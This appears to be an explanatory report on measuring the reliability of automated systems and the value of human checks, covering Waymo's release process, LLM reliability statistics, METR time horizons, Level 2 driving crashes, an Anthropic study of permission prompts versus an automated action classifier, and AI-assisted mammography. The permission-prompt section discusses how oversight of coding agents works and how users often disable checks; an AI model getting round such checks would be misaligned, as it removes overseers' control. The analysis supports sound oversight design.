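Waymo predicts its cars' collision rate by combining real collisions from testing and earlier service with simulations of what could have happened in real events, including near misses. After release, the company checks this prediction against the cars' record.

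Three groups inside Waymo share the release decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and signs off on the release afterward. The board can also limit where the cars drive, how many miles they cover and how quickly the release reaches the fleet.

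Waymo's safety case has a branch for each criterion, with arguments that the criterion is reasonable and that the method can show whether a release meets it. People who are not responsible for the methods write the case, which reduces the temptation to defend one's own work. But they still work for Waymo, and because the company does not publish its targets, outsiders can see what it measures but not how narrowly a release passed.

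No criterion automatically blocks a release. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, so the committee weighs the results together. Even so, a single event has stopped a deployment in the past. This flexibility lets experts use evidence that does not fit a formula, but it also makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to excuse a poor result. Waymo had run such reviews for several years when it released the software with the school-bus fault, which the traffic-rules criterion should in principle have caught.

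### Weighting a language model's results by real use

A language model's test results need weighting, much as driving scenarios do. The weights come from the operational profile, which records how often each kind of task occurs in real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the chance that a model completes a stated number of future tasks drawn from that profile without a failure.

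Their method starts with the number of successes on each kind of task. Related kinds, such as two sorts of programming problem, share a statistical starting assumption, so results on one inform the estimate for the other. The method then multiplies the estimated success rate for each kind of task by that kind's share of real use and adds the products. Because nobody knows the right starting assumption, the researchers try a range of them and report a band of results.

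They tested four models on two sets of coding problems and two of reading questions. GPT-4o answered 91% of yes-or-no questions on short passages correctly but only 55% of multiple-choice questions from school exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. A change in the mix of questions therefore affects the two models very differently:

| Share of exam questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
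| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

They would perform about equally for a buyer with mostly short passages, but would differ by 26 points for one with mostly exam questions.

The 55% figure warrants some caution. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the same model, scored 82% on the same exam questions, so a fault in the test may explain part of the gap. The paper's table also gives Claude Haiku 3.5 the highest score on these questions, while its text ranks that model last. The paper uses the sizes of the test sets as a stand-in for real use, which is fine for demonstrating the method but does not describe any actual user.

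The elaborate statistics did not consistently improve accuracy either. In simulations where the researchers knew the true reliability, estimates from their method and from simpler ones were mostly within about one and a half percentage points of it. The main benefit of their method is a range that reflects the uncertainty when data are scarce. The invoice firm can get the profile directly from a year of payment records, so simple weighting would probably be enough.

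Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that the model starts each task with no memory of the previous one. They exclude agents that work through a chain of dependent steps; such agents need other measurements.

### Repeated runs and long chains

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so one success may be luck. Researchers use two measures of repeated attempts. "Pass@*k*" is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and "pass^*k*" is the chance that all of them do. If a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time, its pass@8 is more than 99.99%, but its pass^8 is only 17%.

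Pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is the right measure when something can reliably pick out the good attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats a large gap between the success rates for one attempt and for several as a sign that a model can find solutions it does not produce consistently. A firm that automates invoice payments needs pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, because a wrong payment is sent before another attempt can correct it.

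Estimates from a few runs are very rough. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates a 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row for an example agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. This figure is the share of possible eight-trial groups from those ten trials that contain no failure. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 17%. But eight successes in ten are compatible with true rates from about 44% to 97%, so the chance of eight in a row could be from 0.2% to about 80%.

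In the largest comparison here, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones, while accuracy rose much more.

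The consistency score for a task is (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. If a model always fails on handwritten invoices, the firm can easily manage the problem by excluding those invoices from the operational design domain (ODD).

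Some other results matter more to the invoice firm. Many models coped well with simulated tool failures but were sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on the airline tasks. The newest models broke the rules much less often, but a firm that pays bills should still test amounts separately. Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks and one set-up for each, so their scores are a poor guide to how a particular product will perform.

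*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. This is convenient for comparing releases, since the firm can see which invoices the old release solved on every run and the new one solves only on some. Running the same 173 invoices five times measures how much the model varies on those invoices but gives almost no information about others, so the results can't be treated as 865 independent trials.

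Errors also accumulate within a single task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the result, it completes 50 steps correctly with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.98% of steps right. These figures assume that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. If the agent or a checking program repairs half the errors in time, the success rate rises to about 78%. For a four-step task, such as reading, matching, deciding on and paying an invoice, the success rate is 96% without repairs.

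### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, which is usually several times as long as the model takes. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which can be much shorter. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

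*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) contains METR's newest measurements. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had earlier found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. If a week is the length of task that models complete 50% of the time, and the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% task lengths still holds, the 80% length would be about seven hours, though this is an inference.

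The rapid growth in AI time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. METR's earlier task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

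Time horizons are little help to the invoice firm, which needs more than 98% success on a task of a few minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The firm could, however, use METR's finding that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A firm can exclude the tasks that the agent always fails, but it needs to check every result on the mixed ones.

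### Leaked tests and real work

A test overstates a model's ability if the model has had access to the answers. The huge amount of text used to train a model may include published test questions, and an agent with a web browser may look up the answers. If half of the firm's 173 test invoices had leaked in this way, the remaining 87 or so would show only that the error rate on new invoices was below about 3.4%.

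Leakage can happen inside the firm too. An employee who improves the model's instructions by studying its mistakes on certain invoices can no longer use those invoices as a test. The firm should keep a separate test set that nobody opens until the instructions are final, and replace it after use.

The answer key may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Leaving those out raised the models' accuracy and made them look less overconfident. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

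A clean, correct test can still differ from the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. They gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that newer versions of both, and four other models, still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

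Eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, but METR's experience is similar. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. It found that agents did worse on messier work and when people judged the whole result. In the November update, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. The comparison mixes different tasks and methods, so the exact multiples mean little, but method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

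Copying invoices is closer to a benchmark task than research is, because a clerk can check every answer, but the firm should still rely on its own test cases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing minimum results before the first run and keeping the measures separate, so that a high score on one cannot hide a low score on another. For the March release, the firm could require at most 20 errors in 1,700 invoices from shadow running, and at most five errors in 210 invoices of each kind. It could also submit 300 invoices with changed bank details and require the system to hold every one. Even if the system held all 300, its failure rate on such invoices could still be up to 1%, so the firm should keep the separate program that compares account numbers.

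## Using people to check the system

A system that passes its tests will still make some errors, and most organisations plan to catch them by having a person check its work. This adds safety only when the person catches errors that would otherwise get through. Managers easily overestimate how often people catch such errors, because checking a machine that is nearly always right is harder than it looks.

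### Why people are poor at watching reliable machines

In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on chemical plants and similar industries, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who automate a job because people are unreliable still leave people the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

People find it hard to watch for rare failures. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the system needs an automatic alarm instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

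Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An operator who has spent a long time only watching may overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether the plant or the correction is at fault. A takeover also takes more skill than ordinary work, because it usually comes when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on what they had learned by running the plants by hand, experience that later generations would not have. The invoice firm could have the same problem in a few years, when clerks who have never entered invoices by hand replace Maria.

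The person also needs time to understand the situation. Plant operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only seconds to act must rely on very little information.

A machine's good record also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without enough checking. People may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow a recommendation they could have recognized as wrong. Laziness is only part of the reason, since skipping the checks usually causes no visible problem. If the model enters 99% of routine invoices correctly, a clerk who approves them all unread will be right 99% of the time, and may hear about the other 1% only when a supplier complains.

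### Takeover and attention in cars

In cars, researchers can measure how quickly a person takes over from the system. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 papers on Level 3 driving, where the system asks the person to take over. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

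Timing takeover requests for the average driver would be dangerous, because some drivers need far longer. But drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. Even then, a driver who has begun to steer may not yet understand the traffic.

At Level 2 there may be no request to take over, because the driver should already be watching. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that drivers with their hands off the wheel look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at places where danger may appear. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which people drove less steadily after taking over from automatic steering, moving further sideways and coming closer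 to a collision.

### The crash record

Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads but requires them to keep watching. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated both and reported its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in its lane. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Three people died in the two crashes. Neither the drivers nor the systems braked or steered before impact, although in each case the driver just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles.

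The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. Ford's cars monitored their drivers with a camera, but a brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer. The camera also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. The Philadelphia driver was also speeding and impaired, so automation was not the only cause.

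Regulators have continued to investigate similar crashes. In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson reported on three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving system was reportedly on.

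An automated system can be on during a crash without being to blame. When a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman in 2026, the driver told police that the self-driving feature was on. The NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026). NHTSA's separate investigation of 3.2 million Teslas is more relevant to human checking, because it began after crashes in which the feature failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility.

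The number of crashes is also hard to interpret without the distance driven. Ford says its customers have driven a billion hands-free miles, as Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, people would cause about 11 deaths over that distance, so the three deaths do not show that BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Nor do they show that it is safer, because motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads and the NTSB considers the federal data on such crashes incomplete.

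Larger studies have not found clear evidence that Level 2 systems improve safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, or IIHS (2024), compared crash rates for Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with neither. Cars that also had Nissan's Level 2 system had 62% fewer, but the system may not explain the difference. The extra reduction was the same on slower roads, where the system is much less useful, and cars with the system were more likely to have better headlights. The researchers also could not tell whether the system was on at the time of each crash. These were older cars, so newer systems may do better.

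Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles, with the person driving and the machine intervening if the person misses a danger. PARTS, a partnership that combines police crash reports with manufacturers' equipment data, linked it to a reduction of up to 60% in rear-end injury crashes. This arrangement suits both people and machines better, because driving keeps the person busy and a sensor works as well after an hour of empty road as in the first minute.

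Reminding people to pay attention may achieve less. In IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), Mazdas with the largest set of features had 39% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Most added features increased the benefit, but an alert for tired or distracted drivers did not. IIHS suggests the alert may have come on too rarely to make a difference.

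### A test of permission prompts

Users of AI agents often have to approve actions one at a time, which is the approver's role in Feng and colleagues' scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced these prompts with software that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The change applies to most individual and team plans.

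Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study. They did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The researchers then gave the same commands to the automated check:

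| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the automated check alone. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. That they caught only six suggests that the testers and the automated check tended to miss the same commands.

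Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Bainbridge wrote about fading attention. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure elsewhere. Anthropic sells the product and was testing a change it wanted to make. The setting was artificial, and developers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully than the testers, who had no stake in the code. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in this test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands but been useless. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that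 these problems probably don't reverse the result, at least for obvious dangers.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

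In ordinary use, people approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. The difference suggests that people engage more with a plan, which they can compare with what they want done, while judging a single command often requires knowing what came before it and what comes next. People could approve most commands without being careless, since most are probably safe, and they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so neither rate measures how well they catch unsafe actions.

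Frequent prompts can also lead people to remove the check altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how Claude Code users' habits changed with experience, using earlier data from when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to around 9%.

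Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. That may be a better use of their attention, but the data do not show that they watch closely. Users who have turned approvals off can't stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is also more sceptical, and describes experienced users as not intervening much more often.

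The reasons for interruptions also vary. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. These interruptions help steer an agent, but they are weak evidence of how often people catch a dangerous action. Interrupting an agent halfway through a long edit can save the rest of the work, but a user may also notice the danger too late, such as after a payment has gone out and stopping the agent won't recover the money.

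The agent can do some of this work by stopping when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

### A trial in which people and AI did better together

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that human checking can work well with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that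 scored 10.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The total includes cancers found at screening and those that doctors diagnosed in the following two years, before the next screening. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women both with and without AI. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

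The benefit looks less certain in the counts than in the percentages. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI than without it (338 versus 262). But the number diagnosed between screenings fell only from 93 to 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have caused no trouble for years, or ever. The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

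Rarity alone cannot explain why these radiologists did so much better than the testers who clicked on prompts, since fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the same repetitive work in Germany, where radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. Radiologists probably do better because reading the image is their main task and they can judge the evidence in it without relying on the AI. A permission prompt interrupts some other task, and the user may see only a line of code.

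The radiologists and the AI also seem to miss different cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* drew on past mammograms to test the version used in Sweden. The AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and scored the rest lower. It also gave the top score to 45% of the cancers found between screenings in women whom radiologists had cleared. A top score can get a mammogram a second look, though it is not a diagnosis. In the permission test, by contrast, people caught almost nothing that the software missed.

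The AI also helped direct the radiologists' effort. Every mammogram still got at least one human reading, and the most suspicious got two. This differs from asking someone to watch the AI and wait for it to fail.

However, the two studies made different comparisons. The Swedish trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working alone. It shows that AI helped radiologists, but it did not measure how many cancers the AI would have found without them. The permission test compared people with software and shows that those people would have added little.

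Showing people the AI's answer risks automation bias, since a radiologist who sees a low score may read the image less carefully. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another design, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This combination also did better than conventional reading. It keeps the human judgements independent, but it does not reduce the number of readings the radiologists do.

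### What a weak check is worth

The invoice firm's cost formula shows why it needs to know how good its reviewers are. With clerks who catch 80% of errors, the threshold for skipping the check was about 1.7%. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, and the costs stayed the same ($4 for a check, $300 for an uncaught error and $10 for re-entry), the threshold would be

4 / (0.136 × 290) ≈ 10%

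The threshold rises because the check has become nearly worthless, not because the model has improved. Suppose the model gets 5% of some kind of invoice wrong:

| Check | Expected cost per invoice |
|---|---|
| None | $15.00 |
| Catches 80% of errors | $7.40 |
| Catches 13.6% of errors | $17.03 |

A good check halves the cost, but a weak one can cost more than no check. A manager who saw only that a clerk had approved every invoice could not tell which kind of check the firm was paying for.

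A reflexive click is much cheaper than a six-minute check. At the same wage, ten seconds of a clerk's time costs about 11 cents, so the click could pay for itself even if it caught only 13.6% of errors. But about 86% of the errors would still get through, so the firm should not count the click as a safeguard when it decides how much the model may pay.

### Designing a check that works

People should make fewer, larger decisions, with enough information to judge each one. Instead of clicking through 500 payments, Maria could review a one-page summary of the batch that lists new suppliers, unusual totals and any amount that differs sharply from the previous month. If the model wrote the summary, it could leave out its own mistakes, so the firm should have separate software produce it, and Maria would still check 20 invoices in full. Because one careless approval would release all 500 payments,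 the software should also hold the batch until she has recorded the results of those checks.

For those 20 invoices, the clerk should read the amount from the document and type it in before seeing the model's entry. This follows the screening design in which radiologists did not see the AI's result. It takes longer than comparing two numbers on a screen, but it prevents the clerk from agreeing with the model out of habit.

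The clerks also need practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At the firm, each clerk could enter some ordinary invoices from scratch every week, including a few of the kinds that the model normally handles. New clerks would need more practice than Maria does.

The firm can plant errors to measure what share the clerks catch. At a 1% error rate, the 400 invoices it already checks each month contain only about four real errors, and it will not learn about the ones the clerks miss. It could add ten invoices a month with known mistakes, such as a changed digit or a duplicate bill, and have software remove them before payment. Even after five months, if the clerks had caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 90%.

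Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. The warning applies here because ten planted errors would more than triple the number that the firm's clerks see. The firm can reduce the problem by telling clerks in advance that it plants errors, identifying each one soon after the check, and leaving them out of the model's error record. It should also treat the measured catch rate as slightly too high, because clerks who see more errors may look harder. If the catch rate is low, the firm should change the workload or the screen before blaming the clerks.

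Finally, the firm should set hard limits before work starts, when nobody is tired or hurrying to finish. BlueCruise let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using the system and set the cruise control as much as 20 mph above the speed limit (NTSB, 2026). Anthropic's auto mode is stricter about some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. The automated check should never approve them, and a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The firm's $5,000 payment limit should be just as hard to bypass. If it proves too low, the finance manager can raise it for future batches, but a clerk facing a queue of unpaid invoices should not be able to raise it with a click.

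## Which tasks to hand to a language model

A firm that has a language model enter its invoices could also use it to answer suppliers' complaints, rewrite the payment software or look for fraud. The firm has to decide which of these tasks to give the model.

### Five questions about a task

- Can someone check the result for less than it costs to produce?
- What does an error cost, and can anyone undo it?
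- How common are unusual cases?
- Does the model signal doubt when it is likely to be wrong?
- Who answers for the result?

Delegation with a full check saves time only when checking is quick enough. Suppose a person needs *h* minutes to do a task and *v* minutes to check the model's attempt. A share *p* of the attempts are wrong, and the person does those again from scratch. The delegated task then takes *v* + *ph* minutes on average, which is less than *h* only if

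*v*/*h* < 1 − *p*

Delegation saves time only if the time to check an attempt, as a fraction of the time to do the task by hand, is smaller than the fraction of attempts the model gets right. Suppose the model gets 80% of its attempts right and a person redoes the rest by hand. A clerk needs 30 minutes to write a reply to a supplier's complaint and 5 to check a draft, so delegation cuts the average to 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11 minutes. The firm's lawyer needs 60 minutes to work out whether a contract allows a surcharge and 50 to check the model's answer, because checking means reading the same contract. Delegation then takes an average of 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 62 minutes, longer than doing the work by hand. The lawyer will be tempted to save time by skimming the contract, which makes the check worse.

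The harm an error does depends on how the output is used. A rude reply to a supplier is harmless as an unsent draft, but the firm may lose the supplier if the model sends it. A firm can therefore make many tasks safer by asking the model for a draft or a recommendation instead of an action. Published evidence is also better for tasks in which the model doesn't act. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* reports that the evidence in computer networks is comparatively strong for models that read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete for models that change settings.

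Unusual cases are easy to miss in a test. If one complaint in a thousand comes from a supplier threatening to sue, a random sample of 500 complaints has a 61% chance of containing no such complaint. Clerks who have answered complaints for years can probably list the unusual ones faster than random sampling would turn them up.

A model's signal of doubt is useful only if it is more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one. Suppose the model gets 90 of 9,000 routine invoices wrong and flags 40% of those as doubtful, along with 5% of the correct ones. It flags about 482 invoices, of which 36 are wrong. The error rate is 7.5% among flagged invoices and 0.6% among the rest, so the clerks know which to check first. If the model also flagged 40% of the correct invoices, it might seem cautious, but the flags would not help the clerks find errors.

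A person has to answer for the result, because a model cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. That person needs the knowledge to judge the result, the authority to reject it and the time to do both. If nobody who understands a task is willing to take responsibility for the model's work, the task is probably not ready to hand over.

### Uneven ability

How hard a task looks is a poor guide to whether a language model will get it wrong, although it usually lets people guess where a human colleague will go wrong. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) revisits the best-known demonstration, a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4 (a leading model at the time), and others used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

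In a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants using GPT-4 on product development and marketing tasks finished 12.2% more subtasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants did worse with GPT-4 on a brand strategy case that required them to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompts. GPT-4 handled the numbers well but missed a point in the interviews, and many consultants followed it. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". The case shows that experienced people may not notice when they have crossed that boundary, though one case is not enough to estimate how much of a consultant's work lies beyond it.

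GPT-4 is long out of date. The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They wrote 136 sets of simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each set has four versions that differ in details such as names or layout. They ran 18 models six times on every version and estimated how often a model would get sixteen out of sixteen tries right, with four tries on each version.

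| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The unevenness has therefore persisted, although these figures exaggerate how badly models compare with people. The test included only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed and at least three of four people had solved. Individual people still answered only 90.8% correctly, below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked people to answer each task sixteen times. If they had, and people's errors were independent, people would have got all sixteen right about 21% of the time, but a careful person's errors are probably not independent.

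The difficulty of a task for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for models. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects and read text in images, where the models were weak. This matters to a firm that receives scanned invoices, because a clerk may not think of reading a smudged total as the difficult part of the job. The gap can be much wider on tasks built around vision. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six models solved 10.6% of the visual problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. Developers have since replaced all six models.

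Success on one case is also weaker evidence about similar cases than it seems. When one of the 12 best models failed any version in a set, it usually failed only one of the four. Gans also observes that small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can flip a model's performance. If a model enters one invoice correctly, that is therefore limited evidence that it will enter the same supplier's next invoice correctly, even if the two look alike.

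Using a second model to check the first helps less than might be expected, because models tend to fail on the same version of a task. On one set of spatial puzzles with four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and the other three caused few errors. There is no reason to expect a program that compares the total with the purchase order to make the same mistakes as the model.

A firm also can't count on the model to express doubt when it is wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the failures they examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. They did not count hedging in correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models hedge more often when they are wrong. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses.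 Such profiles would help firms choose what to test, but firms would still need to test models on their own cases.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has the best check of any field, provided that someone writes the proof in a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, such as Lean. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. A proof with a gap fails unless the writer marks the missing step as assumed, and Lean can list every assumption that a finished proof relies on. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers.

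When Lean checks each proof, the model does not need to be reliable. If it finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 independent attempts, and Lean discards the failures with little computation. The model also does not need to signal doubt, and an unusual step does no harm because Lean's kernel checks it like any other.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one people meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Suppose someone writes it as "for every number *n*, there are primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *n*, that differ by at most 2". This looks right, but a model can prove it by choosing the same prime for both. Lean will correctly accept the proof, which shows only that there are infinitely many primes, a fact known since Euclid.

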